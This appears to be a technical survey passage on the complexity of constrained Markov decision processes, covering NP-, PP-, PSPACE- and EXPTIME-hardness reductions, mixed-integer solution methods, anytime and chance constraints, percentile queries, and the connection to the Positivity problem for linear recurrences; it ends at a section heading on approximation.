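With five nodes and $\beta = 0.9$, a Hamiltonian cycle gives 2.44 expected discounted visits to node 1, a cycle of four nodes gives 2.91, and a cycle of three nodes gives 3.69. An example from Eshragh and colleagues shows that a randomized policy can also give 2.44 without following a Hamiltonian cycle. At node 1, the planner starts the three-node cycle 1→4→5→1 with probability $\beta^2 = 0.81$. Otherwise, the planner goes to node 2 and then alternates between nodes 2 and 3 forever. The expected discounted number of visits $v$ satisfies $v = 1 + \beta^2 \cdot \beta^3 v$, so $v = 1/(1-\beta^5)$, as for the Hamiltonian cycle. At every other non-Hamiltonian vertex, the policy also randomizes at one node between a path that returns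 too early and a path that never returns. The linear program can quickly find such a vertex, but the vertex doesn't reveal whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The reduction also works with small numbers. For $\beta = 1 - 1/n$, the totals for $k = n$ and $k = n-1$ differ by roughly $1/n$, so a limit with few digits separates them. If each visit to node 1 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit lies between the two totals, then every cycle through node 1 with fewer than $n$ nodes exceeds the limit, and every policy that never returns to node 1 is worth exactly 1. A feasible policy is therefore worth more than 1 only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. This makes finding the best stationary deterministic policy strongly NP-hard with a single expected-cost constraint, with no FPTAS unless P = NP.

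This argument depends on stationarity. A planner that can count steps may repeat a short cycle a few times and then leave it, so the number of visits no longer identifies a Hamiltonian cycle. Access to the time or the history also changes what a planner can approximate with deterministic policies, because McMahan's approximation schemes come close to the optimum for such policies in polynomial time.

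Feinberg's paper also proves NP-hardness when payoffs have several discount factors, both for deterministic policies and for randomized stationary policies. The conference version, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes and Hamiltonian cycles* (1997), remarks that a minor modification of the problem with one discount factor is solvable in polynomial time. Allowing randomized policies is one such modification.

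The same number appears in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), where the policy is fixed and an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set to minimize the discounted visits to the start. The adversary can use random transitions, but they do not help. The allowed transitions keep the average return time at $n$ or below, and because $\beta^k$ is convex in $k$, any spread around that average raises the number of visits. The minimum reaches $1/(1-\beta^n)$ only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, so even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard.

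### Two constraints and the search for any feasible policy

With one expected-cost constraint, a planner can at least find a feasible deterministic policy quickly. Bellman's recurrence finds a deterministic policy with the lowest expected cost, and if that policy exceeds the budget, every policy does. This method no longer works with a second constraint because, for example, the policy that uses the least fuel may be the slowest.

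*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proves the hardness by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. Take the numbers 5, 4 and 3 and the target 7. Chance picks one of three states with probabilities 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, and in each state the planner moves to goal A or goal B. The planner must reach A with probability at least 7/12 and B with probability at least 5/12. These probabilities add up to 1, so the planner must meet both requirements exactly, and the numbers assigned to A must sum to 7. Assigning 4 and 3 to A works. If the target were 6, the planner would have to reach each goal with probability 1/2. No deterministic policy can do this, but a randomized policy can by tossing a fair coin in every state.

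An algorithm that always finds a feasible deterministic policy when one exists would therefore solve subset sum. The usual kind of approximation, with a guarantee such as "at least half the best value, within both budgets", is also NP-hard because it must still return a feasible policy. An approximation must relax at least one of the constraints.

Delgrange and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-complete for stationary deterministic policies with only two objectives, where each objective is an expected total reward or the expected reward up to a goal. For policies with memory and randomization, the problem takes polynomial time if the number of objectives is fixed, but it is PSPACE-hard if the number can grow and each objective is to visit a different set of states, since the planner may have to remember which sets the run has already visited.

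### Exact methods with yes-or-no variables

Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers, can often handle large instances of NP-hard problems. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned constrained planning into such a program. It keeps the variables $x(s,a)$ and the constraints of the occupancy program and adds a variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each state and action, which must be 0 or 1, with

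$$\sum_a \Delta(s,a) \le 1, \qquad x(s,a) \le M\,\Delta(s,a).$$

The left-hand inequality permits at most one action per state. The right-hand one forces the occupancy of all other actions to zero. $M$ can be any upper bound on the occupancies. For discounted payoffs, $1/(1-\gamma)$ works because the occupancies sum to it. The method also handles several discount factors, for which Dolgov and Durfee knew of no earlier practical algorithm.

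Problems that run until a goal is reached have no such obvious bound. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example in which the planner can go from the start directly to the goal, or to a second state and back. One unit of flow to the goal plus any amount of flow around the loop satisfies the flow equations, so the linear program meant to compute $M$ has no finite maximum. If $M$ is too small, the solver may discard the best policy or wrongly report that none exists. If $M$ is too large, rounding errors can let a small amount of flow through actions that should be forbidden, so the policy is no longer deterministic.

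A safe value does exist. With $m$ states besides the goals and a smallest positive transition probability of $p$, no deterministic policy that is sure to reach a goal uses any action more than $p^{-m}$ times on average. This bound is exact for a chain in which each step succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise sends the process back to the start. It is also useless in practice, since for $p = 0.5$ and 50 states it exceeds $10^{15}$. Schmalz and Trevizan offer two ways round it:

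- Raise $M$ until the solver finds some feasible policy, then divide that policy's cost by the cheapest action's cost. The optimal policy cannot take more actions than this on average, so the quotient is a valid $M$ for a final run. The procedure never stops if the problem has no feasible policy.
- Do without $M$ and declare the actions of each state an ordered set in which at most one variable may be nonzero. Commercial solvers support such sets directly.

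They combined these ideas with a heuristic search that adds states to the program only when a promising policy reaches them. They compared this method with the full mixed-integer program and with a 2023 algorithm by Hong and Williams, which finds the best Lagrange multipliers and then goes through deterministic policies in order of their Lagrangian cost. Each problem had 30 instances, and each method had 30 minutes per instance. The table gives the number of instances each method solved and the mean time it took to solve them.

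| Problem | Full mixed-integer program | Multipliers, then enumeration | Heuristic search with ordered sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with flat tyres, small map, 2 constraints | 30 in 372 s | 30 in 349 s | 30 in 30 s |
| The same, start farther from the goal | 0 | 0 | 30 in 1,064 s |
| Printer with an unreliable part, tight limits | 0 | 0 | 30 in 17 s |
| Two elevators, three passengers | 30 in 196 s | 28 in 64 s | 8 in 528 s |
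| Drone rescue on a 5 × 5 grid, fuel limit | 0 | 30 in 229 s | 0 |

Solution time depends more on the constraints than on the size of the model. In over 90% of the instances with two elevators, the best unconstrained policy already meets every limit, so the multiplier method often finishes almost immediately. The rescue problem has only one constraint, so a large enough multiplier on it always leads to a feasible policy if there is one. When meeting one limit makes another harder to meet, as in the printer problem, there may be no multipliers that make a feasible policy optimal, and enumeration can take a very long time.

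Delgrange and colleagues used mixed-integer programs to approximate the whole set of best trade-offs that stationary deterministic policies can achieve. They succeeded on 13 benchmarks, with models of up to tens of thousands of states. Many of these models had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ such policies, too many to check individually. These results are consistent with NP-hardness, which describes the worst case rather than particular models.

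### Budgets that no run may exceed

In the cases so far, the planner could avoid the hardness by randomizing. This no longer works when the budget applies to every run, as with almost-sure and anytime constraints. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Jeremy McMahan and Xiaojin Zhu, is the first formal study of anytime constraints in MDPs.

An exact algorithm follows from Bellman's principle once the state includes the cost so far, $u$. With time-dependent rewards $r_h$ and costs $c_h$, the best value from step $h$ on is

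$$V_h(s,u) = \max_{a:\; u + c_h(s,a) \le B} \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}\big(s',\, u + c_h(s,a)\big) \Big\},$$

where $V_{H+1} = 0$, and the value is $-\infty$ if no action fits the budget. If costs are random, the planner may take an action only if even its highest possible cost fits. For an almost-sure constraint on the final total, the recursion permits all actions along the way and assigns $-\infty$ to every final total above $B$.

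Suppose the three knapsack items now arrive in sequence in a single state, and no run may cost more than 7. If the planner takes the first item, $u$ rises to 5 and nothing else fits, so the run earns 10. If the planner skips it, both remaining items fit and the run earns 11. Under an expected-cost limit of 7, a randomized planner could again earn 13.33 by always taking the first item and taking the third in two runs out of three. An almost-sure budget of 7 forbids this because the runs that include both items cost 8.

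Randomization does not help when every run must stay within budget. Every action that a randomized policy might take must then be safe, so the planner can always choose the one that leads to the highest value. McMahan and Zhu prove that this yields a deterministic policy that is worth at least as much and still respects the budget. The optimum in the example is therefore 11 over all policies, and the knapsack reduction also covers randomized and history-dependent ones. Finding an optimal policy is NP-hard over a finite horizon even with one state, two actions, and deterministic integer rewards and costs that can differ between steps. It remains NP-hard when rewards and costs do not change over time, provided the MDP can have more states than steps.

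With two constraints, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is again hard. Suppose the item weights add up to 12. Taking an item uses its weight from a resource with a budget of 7, and skipping it uses the same weight from another with a budget of 5. The planner must then use up both budgets exactly, which is again the subset sum problem. Allowing randomized policies avoids this difficulty for constraints on expected costs, but for anytime constraints, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide feasibility even with randomization, unless P = NP.

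A constraint on expected cost cannot replace a strict budget. McMahan and Zhu show that a policy that is optimal under an expected-cost constraint can exceed an anytime budget by an arbitrary amount, and that lowering the expected-cost limit until the policy becomes safe can sacrifice almost all of the value. The optimal value can also jump when the budget changes slightly. In the example, reducing the budget from 7 to 6.99 lowers the optimal value from 11 to 10, because the two lighter items no longer fit together. Methods that rely on small changes having small effects, including linear programming, therefore fail.

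As with the driver's deadline, the best action can depend on the cost so far, not just the number of steps taken. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, one action earns 100 and costs 1, and the other does nothing. A planner who knows the cost so far takes the reward whenever the first step cost 0, for an average of 50. A Markov policy must act the same way in both cases, so it can never take the reward and earns nothing.

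### When the cost table stays small

The running time of the exact recursion depends on how many different totals it must track. McMahan and Zhu build the table forward from the start and include only totals that the planner could reach without ever risking a violation. If $D$ is the largest number of such totals at any step and each action has at most $n$ possible costs, planning takes time proportional to $H|S|^2|A|nD$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

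In the worst case, $D$ grows exponentially with the horizon. In an experiment with random real-valued costs, exact planning took about a minute for only 15 steps, which can produce $2^{15}$ different totals. Low-precision costs keep the table small. With $d$ constraints and costs of $k$ bits, $D$ is at most $H^d\, 2^{(k+1)d}$. If $d$ is fixed and $k$ grows only logarithmically with the size of the MDP, the computation takes polynomial time. For example, if a car measures fuel in whole percentages of its tank, a trip of any length without refuelling has at most 101 different totals.

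McMahan and Zhu point out that their algorithm is polynomial on real computers because these use fixed precision, but this is true only in a formal sense, since the bound contains a factor of $2^{65}$ for 64-bit costs. They acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when the precision or the number of constraints is large. The practical remedy is to measure costs in coarser units, if the application tolerates them.

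The planner doesn't need a table when the budget is zero. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that every run costs zero, so the expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints are equivalent. Avoiding a set of forbidden states is an example. The planner can delete every action that might lead to a violation, repeat this until nothing changes, and solve the ordinary MDP that remains.

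### Independent agents with a shared limit

Planning under strict limits is even harder when agents share resources. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, de Nijs and Stuckey (2020) consider $n$ agents, each with its own MDP, whose actions don't affect one another's rewards or transitions. At each step an agent uses either one unit of a resource or none, and the total use must never exceed that step's limit. Each agent could plan alone if there were no limit, but the limit makes finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon PSPACE-hard.

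The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3:\ (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3).$$

This formula is true: set $x_1$ to true and let $x_3$ be the opposite of $x_2$. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. The reduction uses one agent per variable and has two phases:

1. The agents fix their truth values one by one. If the formula says "there exists" for a variable, its agent chooses the value. If it says "for all", a fair coin decides.
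2. The agents check one clause per step. Each of them announces "true" or "false" and uses one unit of the resource unless that announcement satisfies the clause. The limit is $n-1$ units, so at least one announcement must satisfy it. An agent whose announcement contradicts its fixed value pays a penalty of 1.

The agents can avoid every penalty if and only if they can satisfy all clauses for every outcome of the coin flips, which is the condition for the formula to be true. The best expected reward is therefore 0 if the formula is true and negative otherwise. Each agent has only three states and two actions, and the horizon is the number of variables plus the number of clauses.

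The problem is harder than knapsack because of the quantifiers. The agent for $x_3$ must respond to the coin toss of the agent for $x_2$, although nothing in its own MDP depends on that toss, so a table with a separate policy for each agent is not enough. In the worst case, an optimal policy must consider the joint state of all agents. A table of such a policy is too large, since 50 agents with three states each have about $7 \times 10^{23}$ joint states.

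If the limits only need to hold on average, an occupancy program needs variables only for each agent's own states and actions, so its size grows in proportion to the number of agents. Another polynomial-time method sets a penalty for using the resource at each step, plans for each agent alone under these penalties, and uses a small linear program to mix the resulting policies and update the penalties. But in an actual run, too many agents may use the resource at once, which can cause a blackout in a power network. De Nijs and Stuckey therefore use the relaxed plan only as a starting point and replan during execution when the risk of a violation becomes too high. This keeps every run within the limits and takes less computation and earns higher rewards than naive replanning, but the result is not guaranteed to be optimal.

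## Limits on the probability of a bad total: chance constraints, value-at-risk and percentiles

A chance constraint allows violations with total probability at most $\delta$, whereas a strict budget rules out every overrun, however unlikely. Researchers use the term for two problems of very different difficulty. The first is to limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, such as a robot hitting a wall. A planner that can randomize can solve this with the linear program for expected costs. The second is to limit the probability that an accumulated cost exceeds a budget, such as a trip taking more than 60 minutes. This is harder because even computing that probability for a fixed policy is intractable unless P = PP.

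### One extra bit for unsafe states

To limit the probability of a collision, add one bit to the state that records whether a collision has happened, and charge a cost of 1 at the step where the bit changes. The bit changes at most once. A run's total cost is therefore 1 if the run ever becomes unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the expected total cost is the probability of a collision. If $\psi_t$ is 1 when $s_t$ is the first unsafe state of the run and 0 otherwise, then

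$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \psi_t\Big] = \Pr(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t).$$

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) derive this identity for an infinite horizon in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*. The identity turns "at most 5% of runs may collide" into an expected-cost constraint with a limit of 0.05. The number of states at most doubles, so a planner can find an optimal randomized policy in polynomial time if the horizon has polynomial length. A minimum probability of reaching a goal by step $h$ fits the same form if the planner treats every non-goal state at step $h$ as unsafe.

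An older approach limits the probability of being unsafe at each step separately. It relies on Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities. The approach is safe but can be very cautious. If 5% of runs collide at the first step and stay in the collision state for ten steps, the ten probabilities add up to 50%.

The knapsack problem also reduces to chance-constrained planning when the policy must be deterministic, so finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) studies this problem with a limit on the probability of failure in risky states. In the reduction, taking an item leads to a risky state with probability proportional to the item's weight, and the limit on the failure probability acts as the capacity of the knapsack.

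Discounting can also leave a planner with no optimal policy. Suppose the planner must reach a goal with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, minimize discounted cost. It can wait for free or go to the goal at a cost of 1. Waiting $n$ steps lowers the discounted cost to $\gamma^n$, so a longer wait is always better, but waiting forever misses the goal. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves that an optimal policy may not exist for this kind of problem. It also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some stationary deterministic policy achieves the highest probability at a discounted cost below a given threshold.

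### Counting subsets

A constraint can also apply to a total. Suppose a process has four stages with possible costs of 3, 5, 2 and 4, and a fair coin flip at each stage decides whether the process incurs that cost or none. What is the probability that the total is at most 7?

The expected total is easy to compute, since it is half of 14, or 7. Finding the probability requires counting the subsets of {3, 5, 2, 4} that add up to 7 or less, out of 16 equally likely ones. These are the empty set, the four single numbers, and the pairs 3+2, 3+4, 5+2 and 2+4. The other two pairs and all larger subsets exceed 7, so the probability is 9/16.

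With 60 stages there are about $10^{18}$ subsets. If the costs are small whole numbers, a table of how many subsets produce each total gives the answer quickly, but if they have 20 digits, the table may need as many entries as there are subsets. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, show that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. They study Markov chains, which are MDPs with one action per state. Fixing a stationary policy turns any MDP into such a chain. For acyclic chains, which never return to a state they have left, deciding whether the total stays within a budget with at least a given probability is PP-complete.

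The budget question is in PP because a coin-tossing algorithm can simulate the chain, add up the costs and accept if the total is within budget. Its hardness is proved by a reduction from the problem of counting subsets whose sum is below a limit, and this reduction may call the solver more than once. A theorem of Seinosuke Toda implies that a polynomial-time algorithm for the budget question would give one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with NP and continues upward.

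Estimating the probability is easy by comparison. Ten thousand simulated runs give an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Distinguishing a probability just above the threshold from one just below it can take far more runs, and in the example with 60 stages the two can differ by $2^{-60}$.

### Decisions under a chance constraint

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, studied two planning problems. In one, the planner maximizes the probability that the total reaches a target. In the other, which they call a chance-constrained Markov decision problem, the planner optimizes another objective subject to a constraint on that probability. They proved both problems NP-hard and gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for each.

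*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) is mainly about learning such policies from samples, but it also gives a short proof of NP-hardness. The proof reuses the knapsack reduction for strict budgets. Nothing in the constructed MDP is random, so under a deterministic policy the probability of exceeding the budget is 0 or 1, and the chance constraint is equivalent to a strict budget. The construction divides the value and weight of the $j$th item by $\gamma^{j-1}$ to cancel the discounting.

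Randomization raises the value here but does not make the problem easier. With the earlier items (values 10, 6 and 5, weights 5, 4 and 3, capacity 7) and 10% of runs allowed to exceed the capacity, the best deterministic policy still takes the last two items, for a value of 11. A randomized policy can take the first item with probability 0.1 and then take the other two as well. These runs are worth 21 and the rest are worth 11, for an average of 12. In general, if all items together exceed the capacity, the optimum is $(1-\delta)$ times the best knapsack value plus $\delta$ times the value of all items, so computing it solves the knapsack problem. The example also shows a weakness of chance constraints. They do not penalize a run for exceeding the budget by more once it exceeds it at all, so the runs that go over the capacity of 7 here reach a weight of 12.

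NP-hardness is a very weak lower bound once random outcomes and decisions alternate. Haase and Kiefer assume nonnegative integer costs written in binary and a target that the process reaches with probability 1 under every policy. They ask whether some policy, possibly dependent on history, makes the total cost satisfy a given constraint with probability at least $\tau$. The constraint may be a single bound, such as "at most 10", or a Boolean combination of bounds, such as "at most 10, or more than 20 but at most 30".

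| Model | Single bound | Boolean combination of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic chain | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Any chain | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Acyclic MDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any MDP | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | EXPTIME-complete |

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications outputs a positive number. Repeated multiplication can make that number exponentially long. A small Markov chain with loops can imitate such a circuit, using branches to add and running parts in sequence to multiply. Haase and Kiefer (2016), in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, showed that computing the quantiles of a chain's total cost is in the counting hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with PP and lies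 within PSPACE. This is evidence that the problem is not PSPACE-hard.

For acyclic MDPs, a recursive procedure needs only polynomial memory. From a state $q$ with cost $c$ so far, it tries every action and every outcome, and computes

$$p(q,c) = \max_a \sum_{q',k} \Pr(q',k \mid q,a)\; p(q',\,c+k),$$

where $k$ is the cost of the step. The recursion goes no deeper than the number of states, and the procedure can forget each branch once it has the value.

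The matching lower bound is a reduction from a game in which two players go through a list of numbers and alternately decide whether to include the next one. One player wins if the included numbers add up to exactly $T$, and deciding whether that player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete. In the MDP, the planner plays as this player and fair coins replace the opponent. If the planner's total must be exactly $T$, this completes the reduction, because the planner can succeed with probability 1 if and only if it has a strategy that reaches $T$ for every sequence of coin tosses.

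If the only requirement is a total of "at most $B$", a planner can meet it by including nothing, so Haase and Kiefer reward spending. Each time the process incurs a cost $k$, it stops immediately with small probability $k/M$, and the run succeeds if the total is still at most $B$. A run that reaches the end without stopping early fails. The chance of success is then roughly proportional to the amount spent before passing the limit, so the best plan is to aim for a total of exactly $B$.

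As with the driver's deadline, the best action can depend on the amount already spent. If one fixed action per state were always enough, an algorithm could guess those actions and check them with a solver for PP problems. The counting hierarchy would then collapse, which Haase and Kiefer consider implausible.

In an MDP with loops, a run can take exponentially many steps to use up a budget written in binary. The EXPTIME-hardness proof uses countdown games, in which two players move along edges with positive weights and one of them tries to make the weights sum to exactly $T$. Expressing "exactly $T$" requires two bounds, at most $T$ and not at most $T-1$. The 2014 paper left open the complexity for a single bound. The trick that rewards spending fails in MDPs with loops because very long paths have doubly exponentially small probabilities, so the threshold $\tau$ would need exponentially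 many digits.

Balaji and colleagues nearly settled the complexity of the case with a single bound. If every step costs 1, staying within a budget $H$ means reaching the target within $H$ steps. They proved that, with $H$ in binary, deciding whether an optimal policy for this goal starts with a given action is EXPTIME-complete. This doesn't settle the complexity of deciding whether the best probability is at least $\tau$, which might be possible without identifying the best first action. They left the corresponding threshold question for expected reward open.

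When the process can loop, the problem remains hard even if no risk is allowed. Haase and Kiefer prove that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a planner can, with probability 1, collect a utility of at least $U$ at a cost of at most $C$.

### From probabilities to quantiles

These upper bounds come from the exponential-time algorithm in the commuting example, which builds a larger MDP that tracks the cost so far and uses a single marker for all totals above the largest cost bound. Costs are never negative, so a total above that bound stays above it, and its exact value doesn't matter.

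The larger MDP also connects the two meanings of a chance constraint. Its marker is an unsafe state, so requiring the total to exceed $B$ with probability at most $\delta$ limits the probability of entering that state. A randomized planner can therefore use the occupancy program to maximize expected reward under this limit in pseudo-polynomial time.

A quantile query is the reverse problem of finding the smallest budget that suffices with probability at least a given $\tau$. Binary search solves it, because the probability of staying within a budget never falls as the budget grows. In the four-stage example with $\tau = 0.75$, the answer lies between 0 and 14. Binary search first tests a budget of 7, which is too small because it succeeds with probability only 9/16. It then tests 11, 9 and 8, which succeed with probabilities 14/16, 12/16 and 10/16. Since 9 is enough and 8 is not, the answer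 after four tests is 9.

If the process has loops, the search needs a starting budget that is certain to be large enough. Let $n$ be the number of states, $p$ the smallest positive transition probability and $k_{\max}$ the largest cost of a step. From any state, the process reaches the target within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. Haase and Kiefer conclude that under every policy the budget

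$$k_{\max} \left\lceil n\left(\frac{-\ln(1-\tau)}{p^n} + 1\right)\right\rceil$$

suffices with probability at least $\tau$. With ten states, $p = 0.5$, costs up to 100 and $\tau = 0.95$, this is about 3.1 million, and binary search needs 22 questions. The bound grows exponentially with $n$, but the number of questions grows only with its number of digits, which is polynomial. Quantile queries are therefore as hard as the single-bound question, up to polynomial factors.

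If the reward is the negative of the cost, maximizing value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the same as minimizing the budget that suffices with probability $1-\alpha$. The VaR is the negative of the smallest such budget, so it is $-9$ at level 0.25 in the four-stage example. A planner can find the best VaR by running the binary search over budgets and computing the best policy for each one. To avoid the exponential table, the planner has to accept some error. McMahan's approximation schemes, which allow a small overrun of the budget, also cover chance constraints.

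### Several percentiles at once

A delivery firm might want half its trips to take less than 30 minutes, 95% to take less than an hour, and at least half to stay below some fuel limit. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study lists of such requirements, each of the form $\Pr(f_i \ge v_i) \ge \alpha_i$, where $f_i$ is a payoff computed from one of several weights. Policies may randomize and use the whole history, and all input numbers are in binary. In the table, the query is the list of requirements with their thresholds. The running times are polynomial in the size of the model, except in the last row, where they are pseudo-polynomial in it and depend on the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

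| Payoff | One requirement | Several on one weight | Several weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single weight in the run | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exponential in the query, PSPACE-hard |
| Long-run average, upper limit | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Long-run average, lower limit | Polynomial | Exponential in the query | Exponential in the query |
| Sum up to a goal, no negative weights | Pseudo-polynomial in the query, PSPACE-hard | The same, if all share one goal | Exponential in the query, PSPACE-hard |
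| Discounted sum, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Pseudo-polynomial, NP-hard | Exponential in the query, NP-hard | Exponential in the query, PSPACE-hard |

Long-run averages are easy to handle because early costs don't affect them. Every run eventually settles in a region of states that it never leaves. The planner can find the best average in each region where it can stay forever. If there is a single requirement, it then only has to maximize the probability of reaching a region whose best average is good enough, which doesn't require tracking a total.

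The two kinds of average differ when the running average keeps oscillating. The upper limit is the highest level the average keeps returning to, and the lower limit is the lowest. With upper limits, a planner with two conflicting weights can alternate between them in ever longer phases, so that each average keeps returning to its own maximum, but with lower limits the planner must keep both averages high at the same time.

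Discounted sums need a tolerance because a run can produce infinitely many different totals within a bounded range. Randour and colleagues connect the exact problem to a long-standing open problem that is not known to be decidable, so there may be no algorithm that answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. With a tolerance, the planner can stop tracking once the remaining payoffs are negligible. At a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs of at most 1 per step, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003. The algorithm then answers correctly except when the requirements are met or missed by a margin within the tolerance. Haase and Kiefer's results strengthen the NP-hardness in the last row to PP-hardness, even with one requirement.

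With two or more weights, the planner may have to randomize, whichever payoff function is used. Suppose its only decision is between two options, one with a payoff of 1 on the first weight and 0 on the second, and the other with the reverse. If each payoff must be at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, the planner must choose each option with probability 1/2. No run reaches 1/2 on both weights, but the requirements are met because they constrain each probability separately. A planner that needs to meet all targets in the same run must constrain their joint probability instead.

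If weights can be negative as well as positive, percentile queries on sums of several weights become undecidable. A total above the limit may later fall back below it, so the table of totals can no longer stop at the limit.

### One weight that can rise and fall

Does the question remain decidable with a single signed weight? Nobody knows. Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm would settle an old problem in number theory. A linear recurrence sequence computes each term from the previous $k$ terms by a fixed rule,

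$$u_{n+k} = \alpha_1 u_{n+k-1} + \dots + \alpha_k u_n,$$

where $k$ is called the order. The Positivity problem asks whether every term is nonnegative. For example, the rule $u_{n+2} = 1.9\,u_{n+1} - u_n$ with first terms 1 and 0.95 gives 0.805, 0.58 and 0.30, and then $-0.017$. If the coefficient is 1.9999 and the second term 0.99995, the first negative term is $u_{158}$. One can always confirm a "no" by computing terms until a negative one appears. The difficulty is knowing when to stop if none has appeared.

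The reduction encodes the sequence in the planner's success probabilities. Success means that the total weight ends below zero. Let $V(s,w)$ and $V(t,w)$ be the highest probabilities of success from two states $s$ and $t$ with accumulated weight $w$. The construction makes their difference equal to the sequence:

$$V(t,w) - V(s,w) = u_w.$$

A difference is necessary because recurrences can have negative coefficients, which can't be probabilities. For the rule $u_{n+2} = 0.1\,u_{n+1} - 0.05\,u_n$, the process at $t$ with weight $w \ge 2$ returns to $t$ with weight $w-1$ with probability 0.1, moves to $s$ with weight $w-2$ with probability 0.05, and otherwise fails. From $s$ it does the same with the two states exchanged. Subtracting one state's value from the other's gives the recurrence, and the move between states produces the minus sign. Special actions for weights 0 and 1 set the first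 two terms. Rescaling the sequence beforehand makes its coefficients small enough to serve as probabilities without changing the sign of any term.

Suppose the first terms are 0.1 and 0.02. Then $u_2 = 0.002 - 0.005 = -0.003$. In the MDP, the success probability with weight 2 is 6.87% from $t$ and 7.17% from $s$, a difference of exactly $-0.003$ before rounding.

The MDP starts in a third part, which accumulates a random positive weight, taking each value $w$ with probability $2^{-w}$, and then lets the planner choose between $t$ and $s$. Choosing $t$ is optimal if and only if $u_w \ge 0$. Piribauer and Baier compute the exact success probability $\vartheta$ of the policy that always chooses $t$. This takes polynomial time because $\vartheta$ is the sum of a geometric series of matrices. Some policy has a success probability above $\vartheta$ if and only if the sequence has a negative term.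 An algorithm that decides whether the highest probability of a total below zero exceeds a threshold would therefore solve the Positivity problem.

The weights in this MDP are at most $k$ in absolute value, so large numbers are not to blame, unlike in the knapsack reductions. Small changes to the gadgets, or further reductions, give the same hardness for many other quantities:

- the probability that a battery that can also recharge never runs out, which is the chance-constrained version of an anytime budget;
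- the probability and the expected time for a counter to fall below zero;
- quantiles of the total weight before a goal;
- the expected total over only those runs that reach the goal, or with all other runs counted as zero;
- the CVaR of the total before a goal.

Another case is the expected value when a run that reaches the goal collects one nonnegative weight and a run that misses it collects the negative of a second nonnegative weight.

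The reduction shows that planning with signed weights is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. This doesn't prove that planning is undecidable, because Positivity may be decidable. If Positivity is undecidable, so is planning, but a proof that Positivity is decidable would not settle whether planning is. Piribauer and Baier knew of no undecidability proof for any natural problem about a finite MDP with one weight and one objective. Their hardness proof covers only whether the best probability strictly exceeds the threshold. Extending it to "at least" would probably require a bound on how far into the sequence the first negative term can appear, which is the main difficulty in the Positivity problem.

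The Positivity problem was still open in the second half of 2026. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the literature has described it as open since at least the 1970s. *Positivity Problems for Low-Order Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Ouaknine and Worrell, 2013) gave an algorithm for orders up to 5 and showed that one for order 6 would yield major breakthroughs in analytic number theory, about how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

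The Positivity problem is also at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a linear recurrence sequence contains a zero. If $v_n$ is such a sequence of integers, then $v_n^2 - 1$ is also a linear recurrence sequence, and its terms are all nonnegative exactly when no $v_n$ is zero. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) lists the Skolem problem as open after almost 90 years, so no algorithm for the Positivity problem was known then either. Bacik and colleagues report that the Skolem problem is decidable if certain heuristics about gaps between prime numbers hold, but they see reason to think that the Positivity problem is substantially harder.

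They also give a specific integer sequence of order 10 for which they cannot determine whether all terms are nonnegative. The reduction turns the sequence into a finite MDP with one weight, which changes by at most 10 per step. They cannot determine whether any policy for this MDP beats a known threshold.

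## Polynomial-time approximation by tracking budgets and rounding

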